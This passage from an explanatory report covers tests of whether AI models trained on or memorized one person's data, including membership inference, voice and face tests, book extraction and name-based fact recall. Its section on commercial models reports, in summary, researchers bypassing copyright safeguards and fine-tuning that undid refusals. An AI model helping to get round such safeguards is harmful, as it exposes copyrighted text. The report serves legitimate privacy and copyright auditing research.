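The score is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose the scores for one of Mara's reviews average 4 among shadow models trained on it and 2 among the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target model scores 4.5, the ratio is about 20 in favour of membership. For a bland review that averages 4 in both groups, a score of 4.5 would give a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

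By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that puts a threshold on the exact likelihood ratio detects as many members as any test can at a given false positive rate. The shadow-model version only approximates that ratio, but *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) calls it the state of the art when the tester has enough shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for small image classifiers that took about six minutes each to train.

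They also argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to judge these tests. On one image classifier, the simple loss test was right 60% of the time, with equal numbers of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy came from the images with the highest loss, which were all non-members.

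A better measure is the true positive rate (the share of members that the test detects) at a low false positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss test detected no members. The likelihood-ratio test detected 8.4%, although its average accuracy, 63.8%, was only slightly higher than the loss test's. If Mara wants to accuse a company of using her work, she needs a test that rarely flags people whose work the company did not use.

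### One item or any data from one person

An item-level test checks whether one recording, picture or text was used in training, and the tester must have a copy of it. If Mara tests a single podcast episode and gets a negative result, the developer may still have trained on other episodes. A person-level test uses whatever samples of herself she can supply, including ones the developer never had, to look for signs that the model has adapted to her in general. A positive result from a person-level test does not show which of her recordings the developer used or how it obtained them.

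Tests can also target something smaller than a document. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, test whether a particular name or phone number filled a gap in a known sentence. One of their scores compares the candidate with plausible alternatives:

score = ln(probability of the candidate / average probability of the alternatives).

If a model gives "Mara" a probability of 0.004 in the gap and similar names average 0.001, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. Satvaty and colleagues found that existing membership tests do poorly on single names and numbers, even with models trained on the sentences four times. A positive result would also concern a text about Mara, which someone else, such as a journalist, may have written.

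### Fine-tuned voice models

The strongest person-level results so far come from voices. Cai and colleagues tested three voice-cloning models, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, after fine-tuning each on two collections of speech. In one, VCTK, people with various accents read prepared sentences. The other contained British and Irish dialects. From each collection they drew 50 speakers for the models under test and another 50 for shadow models. They fine-tuned on some speakers in each group and kept the rest as non-members.

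The speaker-level test uses three clips of the target person. The tester submits each clip as the reference, with its own transcript as the text, so that the model tries to recreate the recording. After five attempts per clip, the tester joins the generated clips end to end, does the same with the real ones, and measures the cosine similarity between the voice embeddings of the two joined recordings. A high similarity suggests that the developer fine-tuned the model on that person's speech.

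The AUC ranged from 0.841, for XTTS-v2 on VCTK, to nearly 1 for CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS on the dialects. A separate test for single recordings was weaker, but its AUC was at least 0.80 for every model and collection.

Voice embeddings suit the speaker-level test because a recogniser is trained to produce similar embeddings for all of a person's clips, whatever they say and however they say it. Joining the clips helps because recognisers are unreliable on short audio. For XTTS-v2, joining them gave an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.772 for averaging the embeddings of separate clips.

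The evidence that a single recording was used in training lies in details the recogniser discards, such as where the speaker paused and how their pitch moved. Voice embeddings gave an AUC of 0.808 on this task for CosyVoice2. Even that figure may depend heavily on the choice of non-members, because many were recordings of people outside the fine-tuning data, whom the speaker-level method can already detect.

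Cai and colleagues did better by stretching and squeezing the generated speech to line up with the original, then comparing short slices of sound in sequence. This raised the AUC to 0.896. Without the alignment, the test did little better than chance. It still worked when all the non-member recordings came from speakers in the fine-tuning data, so it was detecting the recording as well as the voice. The test is harder to run because the tester has to know which public model the developer started from and fine-tune a shadow copy of it.

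In CosyVoice2, the evidence about speakers and the evidence about single recordings come from different parts of the model. One part works like a language model and chooses a sequence of sound codes, and the other, the decoder, helps turn the codes into audio. Fine-tuning only the decoder left the speaker-level test almost as accurate as before, but the AUC for single recordings fell to 0.685. Fine-tuning only the language-model part had the opposite effect, with an AUC of 0.728 for speakers and 0.818 for recordings.

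The speaker-level test is more sensitive with more clips. In one series of trials with a false positive rate of 1%, it detected about 47% of members from one clip, 82% from three and 95% from seven to nine. These figures may be somewhat too high for Mara, because the researchers drew clips at random from all of each member's recordings, and some were probably in the fine-tuning data. A tester with only new recordings might detect fewer people.

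A negative result doesn't prove that a developer left the person's data out either. Cai and colleagues reduced both tests to near chance by fine-tuning with differential privacy, a method that adds noise to limit the effect of any one item on the model. A service can also weaken the test by shortening the reference clip before the model receives it. Keeping only the first fifth of each clip lowered the speaker-level AUC to 0.695, though cutting clips this short would probably make the service worse for other users.

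### How far to believe a positive result

Cai and colleagues' best query detected 85.3% of the speakers in CosyVoice2's VCTK data at a false positive rate of 1%. It doesn't follow that a positive result is 99% certain. That depends on how many of the people tested were in the data to begin with:

chance that a positive is correct = (0.853 × share in the data) / (0.853 × share in the data + 0.01 × share not in the data).

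The table applies this to 100,000 people.

| Share of people in the data | Correct positives | False positives | Chance that a positive is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 42,650 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,530 | 900 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 853 | 990 | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 999 | 8% |

A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 85, the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. If a former employee of the company has told Mara that her podcast was probably in the data, a positive result makes a strong case that it was. If a union screens all its members in case a few of them were in the data, most of the positive results could be false.

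The 1% is uncertain because so few people took part. If 25 of the 50 speakers were non-members, one non-member whose voice always triggered a false alarm would be enough to produce a false positive rate of 4%. At that rate, the figure in the bottom row would drop from 8% to 2%, while the top row would only fall to about 96%. Testing more clips of the same person might not reveal the error, since a voice that the model happens to reproduce well could trigger it every time.

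An outside tester also has to choose the threshold without knowing who was in the training data. To do this, the tester needs the same model's scores for comparable people who were certainly not in the data, such as speakers who made their first recordings after training ended.

### Person-level tests in other media

*SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) tests whether a person's speech was used to train a speaker recogniser. A recogniser separates speakers better if they were in its training data, placing their clips closer together and further from other people's. The test measures both effects with 103 features. Across five recognisers and three collections of speech, its AUC ranged from 0.700 to 0.994, even though none of the recordings the tester supplied were in the training data, a stricter condition than in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Both studies found men easier to detect than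 women in most cases.

Chen, Zhang and Song also tried Microsoft's commercial recogniser, whose training data are secret. They treated English speakers from a public collection as likely members and Mandarin speakers as likely non-members, and reached an AUC of 0.85. But a recogniser built for English may handle English speech differently whether or not it trained on the speaker, so language alone could explain the result.

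For faces, *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Developers use parts of CLIP in image generators. The tester supplies up to 30 photographs of a person and 1,000 names, including the right one, and puts each name into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of [name]". For each template, the tester finds the name CLIP scores highest for each photograph, then takes the most frequent of these names. The test is positive if this is the right name for at least one template.

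Hintersdorf and colleagues checked the method by adding captioned pictures of 100 celebrities to a collection of 2.8 million images, leaving out 100 other celebrities, and training 18 models from scratch with different numbers of pictures per person. With 75 pictures of each person, the test detected more than 95% of the celebrities who had been included and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of those left out. With ten pictures it detected about two thirds of those included, and with one picture about a quarter.

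They also tested models trained on 400 million images and found no false positives. That result is much weaker, because only eight of the 152 people were absent from the training data. With no errors among eight people, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. The test also depends on captions that name the person, so it could miss a developer who had trained on hundreds of pictures of Mara with no name attached.

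Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, apply a person-level test to fine-tuned language models, using texts that the developer did not train on. The score is

average of ln(probability of the text under the fine-tuned model / probability under a reference model).

The reference can be the model before fine-tuning. The score then measures how much fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of the person's writing, much like the prediction test of style in the last section.

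For a small fine-tuned model, the test's AUC was 0.88 on emails by Enron employees, 0.66 on news websites (each treated as a person) and 0.56 on comments by Reddit users. The Enron emails contained names and signatures, and each of the 136 senders supplied a sizeable share of the data, whereas the Reddit data came from more than 5,000 people. Distinctive habits make detection easier. Adding the same ten-token phrase to all of a Reddit user's comments raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. Limiting each news website to five documents lowered the AUC almost to chance, even when the documents shared such a phrase.

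Even the Enron result is weak at low false positive rates, which matter most. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 4.4% of the senders whose emails were used in training, which would be 3 out of 68 if half of all the senders were in the training data. The table compares the four person-level tests by how much a positive result should raise the tester's confidence that the person's data were used.

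| Test | Model | Members detected | False positive rate | A positive multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | CosyVoice2 fine-tuned on VCTK | 85.3% | 1% | 85 |
| Chen, Zhang and Song | Speaker recognisers | 5.0% to 83.5% | 1% | 5 to 84 |
| Hintersdorf and colleagues | CLIP, 75 pictures per person | over 95% | under 1.8% | over 50 |
| Kandpal and colleagues | Language model fine-tuned on Enron emails | 4.4% | 1% | 4 |

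### Pretrained language models

Pretraining leaves fainter traces of each item than fine-tuning does, because developers often train a language model on each text only once, among billions or trillions of words. Most testers also can't afford to train dozens of reference models of that size, so researchers have mostly relied on scores that don't need them.

Some of these scores seemed to work, with AUCs of about 0.8. However, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the researchers testing them had used texts from before the model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. Texts from different periods differ in subject, wording and format. For example, an article about the 2024 Olympics cannot be in the training data of a model from 2023, and a program could tell that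 from the article without querying the model. When researchers took members and non-members from the same source, such tests often barely beat guessing.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether earlier results were weak because the scores used little compute. They pretrained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and ran the full likelihood-ratio test, using 128 reference models for each target. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, which is not much better than guessing. The test worked better when models were trained on the same data more than once. Training one model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, and another model reached 0.797 after ten passes.

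Even the most confident results were unreliable. The researchers selected the 1,000 texts with the strongest signs of membership from a pool in which half the texts were members, but 287 of those 1,000 were not members. They could not get the model to reproduce any of the other 713 with a meaningful probability. The result for a single text could also change when they trained the model on the same data in a different order.

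Mara could not afford a test this strong, so the results are close to an upper limit on what she could learn about one review from models like these. They may not hold for the far larger models of 2026. With a fixed amount of training data, the test worked better on larger models. When the researchers increased the data along with model size, as developers usually do, the test's success showed no steady trend.

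Combining weak results from many texts can produce a strong one. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.60 on one text has an AUC of about 0.99 on the average of 100 independent texts. Dataset inference combines evidence this way to test whether a developer used a whole collection. But any bias in the comparison also accumulates. If Mara's reviews are slightly easier to predict than the comparison texts for some unrelated reason, testing 100 of them will give strong but false evidence that they were used in training. She would need unpublished reviews of the same kind for comparison, and she may not have any.

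Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, offer a way to create a fair comparison after a model has been trained. Many web pages contain random strings in a known format, such as shortened links or hashes, the codes that software uses to identify files. A tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format. A model that did not train on the real string should treat it no differently from the new ones, so if the tester generates 99 alternatives, the model has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the real string the highest probability. The chance of this happening for both of two such strings is 1 in 10,000.

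Rossi and colleagues tried this method on open models with known training data and correctly identified collections used in training, without false positives. The method tests datasets rather than people. It could work for Mara if her podcast's web pages contained enough random links and nobody else had posted them, but product reviews seldom contain such links. She would also need access to the model's probabilities.

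### Membership without imitation, and imitation without membership

A model can contain detectable traces of Mara without being able to imitate her. For example, the speaker recognisers that Chen, Zhang and Song tested cannot generate speech, and CLIP cannot generate images. Even in image generators, detecting a person may require much weaker traces than producing a likeness does. Hintersdorf and colleagues detected about three in five people who had 25 to 50 pictures among CLIP's 400 million training images. For LDM, an image generator trained on a collection of the same size, Verma and colleagues estimated that the imitation threshold for celebrities was 626 pictures. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but someone with 50 pictures in the training data could plausibly test positive even if that was far too few for anyone to generate her portrait by name.

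A good imitation does not prove membership either if someone gave the model a sample of the person's voice, as Kim and colleagues showed with their retrained VoiceBox. In Cai and colleagues' tests, men in the fine-tuning data had an average similarity score only 0.041 higher than other men, and the gap for women was 0.034. The test relies on that small difference, so a single clone's score is not evidence of membership unless the tester knows how people outside the data score on the same model.

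A likeness is better evidence of training when the model was given no sample of the person. If a portrait of Mara generated from her name alone passes the comparisons described earlier for secret training data, the model almost certainly trained on pictures captioned with her name. Those could be press photographs, so she would still need an item-level test to show that the developer used a picture she had posted herself.

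## What a model has stored: copied works and recalled facts

A membership test can suggest that a developer trained a model on Mara's reviews, but it doesn't show that anyone could extract them from the model. Researchers test what a model has stored by trying to make it reproduce a training text or picture, or state a fact about a person. A long exact copy is close to proof that the model was trained on the text and stored it. A correct fact is much weaker evidence, because many facts are easy to guess from a name.

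### The probability of a copy

Memorization means storing a training item so that the model can reproduce it exactly or almost exactly, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. In the standard test for language models, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text. The model continues by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the passage counts as extractable if the continuation matches the remaining 50 tokens exactly.

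Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a single attempt says little about how often a copy would appear. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of the whole continuation:

probability of a copy = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99).

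The product shrinks quickly. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, it will reproduce the passage about once in 200 attempts. At 50% per token, which is still very good prediction for ordinary prose, the rate is about once in a quadrillion attempts. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

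The researchers checked this 0.1% threshold on books that the models could not have stored. One was a novel published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Leaving aside the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable of its about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion. A passage is therefore very unlikely to reach 0.1% by coincidence.

Exact matching misses copies with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model reproduces one passage exactly with a probability of 14%, but counting two slightly altered versions raises the total to 36%. On Wikipedia text, allowing such changes increased the share of passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. The higher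 figure is still a minimum, because their method adds up only the most likely versions.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) showed that models reproduce more training text when the text appears more often in the data, when the model is larger, and when the prompt contains more of the original. Later work on books confirms all three tendencies but also finds large differences between individual books.

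Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study covered 200 books and 14 models whose parameters are publicly available. The table shows what share of each of two books lies in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books to train Llama.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
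| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

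The developers of all three models trained them on a collection that contains both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from that collection, so an average is almost useless for estimating how much a model has memorized of a particular author's work. Model size alone isn't enough to predict this either, since the smallest of the three models scores highest on *Sandman Slim* in the last column.

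Repetition is a likely reason for the gap between the books, because people quote and copy popular books all over the web. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much of it they could extract from other models. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The only parts of a Ta-Nehisi Coates essay collection it could reproduce were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

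Longer prompts can bring out much more text. Increasing the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80% with Llama 3.1 70B. Because each prompt consists of the book's own text, these percentages measure what the model has stored, not how easily someone without the book could read it. *Harry Potter* is an exception, because the same model generated nearly the whole book from only its first few words, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

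Unlike *Harry Potter*, Mara's reviews may each appear online only once. A model could then have trained on all of them and still be unable to reproduce any. It would be more likely to reproduce a review that shops had copied onto hundreds of product pages.

### Copies from commercial models

Developers train commercial chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and many also filter the output. These safeguards can hide what a model has stored. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only text that came out in the right order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered:

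| Model | Share of the book recovered | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have stored, because each comes from a single run and the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect the refusal more than a lack of stored text. *Harry Potter* is also unusual, since most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered no more than 10%, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well.

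Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can undo the safeguards as a side effect. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o copied at most 26 consecutive words from any of their 81 test books. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models began to reproduce books by more than 30 other authors, sometimes copying more than 460 consecutive words. Fine-tuning on computer-generated stories had little of this effect. The Murakami novels did not contain the other authors' text, so the models must have stored it during pretraining.

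Liu and colleagues' figure of up to 85% to 90% of a book includes many short matches, because they generated 100 texts for each excerpt and counted every run of five or more words that matched the book. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on another, runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the matched text on average, and runs of more than 50 words made up only 6%. Short runs can come from common phrases, although chance matches were far less frequent in the researchers' controls with unrelated books. Long runs are clearer evidence, and some books had many of them. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

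### Copies of photographs

Image generators can also reproduce training pictures, but they rarely do. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption. They found about 100 near-copies, roughly one for every 3,500 pictures tried, and more than half of the near-copies showed a recognisable person. The rate is probably far lower for pictures with fewer duplicates. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research on image generators, describes a clear correlation between the number of duplicates and successful extraction, and notes that removing duplicates reduces copying.

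Copying and imitation probably depend on different kinds of repetition. If a news agency's portrait of Mara appeared on hundreds of websites, a model could memorize that picture, including its background and lighting. Hundreds of different photographs would be more useful for drawing her in a new setting. The imitation threshold is based on the number of images, which could be the same in both cases unless the developer has removed duplicates.

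A face recogniser does not separate them either. It would give a near-copy of a training photograph an excellent score, especially if the tester compared the near-copy with the most similar training photographs, as Verma and colleagues did in their celebrity study. Near-copies are too rare to much affect an average over hundreds of celebrities, but they could dominate the result for one person. A tester should therefore check whether Mara's generated portraits repeat the same pose, clothing and background.

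### What a copy adds to evidence of imitation

A long copied passage is stronger evidence that a model trained on a text than the results of the membership tests in the last section. If a model reproduces 100 distinctive words from one of Mara's reviews, and nobody put those words in the prompt, it almost certainly trained on them. The copy does not show where the developer found the review, which could have been on another site that quoted it.

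Failure to extract a text is much weaker evidence, because Hayes and colleagues could not extract even the training texts that their membership tests had correctly flagged. A different prompt may also extract a text that the first one did not, as the results for *Beloved* illustrate.

Copying can raise an imitation score without showing that the model can imitate Mara. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, rose when it reused sentences from its prompt. A tester who compares the output only with the prompt or the fine-tuning data will miss text copied from the pretraining data.

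Liu and colleagues' results are relevant to Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, in which readers preferred a fine-tuned GPT-4o's writing to that of trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues replaced any passages that repeated the imitated author's text. This would not have caught sentences copied from other authors' books, which might have made a passage seem better written but would be less likely to bring it closer to the imitated author's style. Searching the winning passages for long matches with a large collection of books would show whether copying from other authors contributed to the result.

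### How WikiMem tests for facts about a person

A model can also store a fact about Mara and state it in words that appear nowhere in its training data. Tests for copied text would miss this, so researchers need to test for the fact itself. ProPILE (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) gives a model some of a person's details and checks whether the model can supply a missing one. It covers five kinds of detail, including phone numbers and family relations, and its developers tested it on one small model.

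*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduced a broader test called WikiMem. It uses 243 properties of people, such as occupation, birthplace and spouse, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each property, WikiMem has a sentence such as "Mara's occupation is podcaster" and several paraphrases. The tester puts the true value and 100 false ones into each sentence and measures the model's loss on each version. This is the loss described earlier, but summed over the tokens instead of averaged. A lower loss means the model assigns the sentence a higher probability.

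Comparing these numbers directly would favour common answers. A model will usually find "teacher" more likely than "podcaster" even if it has learned what Mara does. Her name could also suggest an answer by hinting at her gender or nationality. WikiMem tries to correct for both effects:

score = [surprise(generic person) − surprise(Mara)] − α × average of [surprise(generic person) − surprise(similar name)].

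A phrase such as "This person" stands in for the generic person. The similar names are scrambled versions of the real one, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". Staufer sets α to 1. In the invented example below, Mara is a podcaster.

| Occupation | Surprise, "This person" | Surprise, Mara | Average surprise, similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcaster | 9.0 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1 |
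| Teacher | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Nurse | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 |

Before the correction, the model ranks "nurse" as the most likely answer for Mara and "podcaster" as the least likely. After the correction, "podcaster" ranks first, and WikiMem counts the fact as memorized for this phrasing. A separate measure of how strongly the model has memorized the fact is based on the lead of "podcaster" over the runner-up, which is 2.0 here.

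With α set to 1, the generic person has no effect on the score. The term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out, leaving

score = average surprise(similar names) − surprise(Mara).

For "podcaster", this is 8.6 − 6.5 = 2.1, as before. The whole correction therefore depends on the similar names, and scrambled names are poor substitutes because "Enaj Doe" does not suggest a woman as clearly as "Jane Doe" does. WikiMem may count some facts as memorized when the model guessed them from the real name, because the scrambled names did not prompt the same guess.

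### Which people and models WikiMem finds facts for

Staufer applied the test to 200 people from Wikidata, half with a high web presence and half with a low one, and to 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters. It covered occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship. Llama 3.1 8B had a memorization rate of 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known ones. All the models had higher rates for the well-known group, which fits the earlier finding that repetition increases memorization.

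The link with model size is less clear. The table gives results for the lesser-known group, who are closer to ordinary people, although each has a Wikidata entry.

| Model | Parameters | Memorization rate | People with no memorized facts, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 4.4% | 31 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 9.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 11.7% | 12 |
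| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 18.3% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral | 24 billion | 6.9% | 46 |

In three of these four families, the largest model has a lower memorization rate than a smaller one, although Staufer concludes that memorization increases with size. The very small Pythia model does clearly worse than the others in its family, but otherwise the rate doesn't rise steadily with size. Staufer suggests that the developers of the larger Mistral model may have filtered or deduplicated its training data. The strength of memorization did increase with size, from 2.73 for the smallest Pythia model to 3.77 for the largest Llama, so larger models may have a firmer hold on the facts they have memorized.

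The rates also depend on how strictly the tester counts. In Staufer's main figures, a model scores by ranking the true value first across all the phrasings. If one success among the 11 phrasings were enough, the rate for well-known people with Llama 3.1 8B would exceed 80%. Staufer suggests this looser count may be closer to the legal question of whether someone could reasonably obtain the data. But it also makes success by chance more likely. With 101 equally likely values and 11 independent phrasings, the true value would come first at least once about 10% of the time, and more often for a property with few possible values, such as gender.

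### What GPT-4o said about ordinary people

WikiMem needs the model's probability for any sentence the tester chooses, which commercial chatbots do not normally provide. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts WikiMem into a tool called LMP2. For each of 50 properties, the tool gives the model an unfinished sentence about the person, such as "Mara's residence is Le", and has it complete the last word. It repeats this with up to five phrasings and with 20 random pairs of letters in place of the real first two letters. It ranks the answers by how often they appear and how probable they are. Its confidence score is high when the answers converge on one value.

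The researchers first tried the method on eight models, using the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The larger commercial models did best on the famous people, often identifying their religion, party membership and sexual orientation with a precision above 0.8, meaning more than 80% of the selected answers were correct. Confidence was generally lower for the invented names.

Of the 458 European Union residents in the user studies, 155 only answered a survey. The other 303 each entered their name and chose three properties for GPT-4o to complete. Its top answer was right 45% of the time. The researchers' headline result is that GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 properties, the first 11 in the table. The last three rows are for comparison.

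| Property | People who chose it | Correct | Seen or put online by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% | 50% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% | 73% |
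| Citizenship | 28 | 62% | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

The count of 11 overstates the model's knowledge. One of the properties is how many people the participant has killed, and the right answer was presumably zero for nearly everyone. The result for awards comes from three people.

Simple guessing could explain much of the rest. First names indicate gender for most Europeans. Surveys usually find that around nine in ten adults describe themselves as heterosexual, so a program that always answered "heterosexual" might match or beat GPT-4o's 84%. The sample included many people from Poland and Portugal, whose names are often a good clue to their language and citizenship. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) also report in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that accuracy was 50.3%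 among participants who thought their name revealed their background and 28.4% among those who did not.

The results suggest that GPT-4o was not recalling facts from the web. It was right about occupation for only two of the participants who chose it, although most of them had seen theirs online or put it there. It did far better on eye colour, which fewer people had online. Accuracy was also slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common names (50.0%), although recall should be easier when fewer people share a name.

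Staufer and Morehouse report that overall accuracy was 60.8% for facts people had seen or put online and 32.2% for other facts. The difference may be partly because easily guessed facts, such as gender, are also the ones people most often have online. A better test would compare accuracy on the same kind of fact between people who have that fact online and people who don't.

They also argue that GPT-4o was not simply choosing the most common answer, because it did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. That shows it did not always answer "brown", but it could still have been guessing from the person's name, since a Finnish name makes blue eyes more likely than an Italian one does.

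The tool's prompts may also have hinted at some answers. If a participant entered "blue", one of the prompts ended in "bl". The random pairs always contain a vowel, so "bl" and "br" could only come from the participant's own answer. The tool subtracts the model's result for "this person", which should remove some of this advantage, but it also ranks answers by how often they appear. Even with the hint, GPT-4o was right about handedness for only one of 17 people, apparently because it favoured "ambidextrous". Always answering "right-handed" would have been correct for most of them. To measure the effect of the hint, the researchers could assign eye colours at random to invented names and count how often the tool returned the assigned colour.

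Participants considered only 4% of the answers privacy violations, and 72% said they would want chatbots to erase or correct personal data about them. Few had tested the facts that worried people most in the survey. Four tested their phone number and nine tested a medical condition, and GPT-4o got none of these right.

### Recall, inference and control names

A model recalls a fact about a person if it learned that fact in training, and infers the fact if it works it out from other clues, such as the person's name or writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models people's Reddit posts and asked for attributes such as location, gender and income. The best model was right about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a comment about waiting to make a hook turn, an unusual traffic manoeuvre, suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne.

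A model could make the same inference about someone who joined Reddit after its training ended. If Mara pastes a review into a chatbot and the chatbot correctly guesses her age and city, deleting her data from the training set might not change the guess. A stronger model may infer more from the same text without having stored more about her.

A correct answer is good evidence that a model has stored a fact only if the answer is hard to guess. The likelihood ratio used for membership tests also measures the strength of this evidence. Suppose a model always states a fact it has stored. If it could guess Mara's gender from her name 95% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds that it has stored the fact by only 1 / 0.95, or 1.05. If it could guess her citizenship 60% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 1.7. A random guess at her full date of birth would be right less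 than once in 35,000 attempts, so a correct answer multiplies the odds by more than 35,000. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave the famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83, which is very hard to explain without stored facts. Even if the two-digit hint had revealed the day of the month, a random guess would be right only about once in 1,200 attempts.

Control names can show how often a model would give the same answer by guessing. The researchers made up their 100 people by combining common first names and surnames, and most of the models gave some confident answers about them. Several repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for phone number. Confidence alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned something about a person. The invented people had no true attributes, so this test could not measure how accurate the guesses would have been for real people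 with similar names.

A test for Mara could solve this by pairing her real facts with other people's names. The tester would make up 99 names that suggest the same gender, age and nationality, then measure the probability the model gives to her actual birthplace for each of them and for Mara. If nothing in the model set her name apart from the others, it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first, as with the random strings in the last section. Repeating the test with unrelated facts, such as her school and employer, would help rule out coincidence and another person with the same name. The tester would also have to switch off web search.

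## Removing a person from a model

If Mara asks a developer to remove her from a model, she could be asking them to make the model behave as if it had never trained on her data, or to stop it from imitating her. Researchers call both goals identity unlearning, but a model can meet one and fail the other.

### Two goals and two standards

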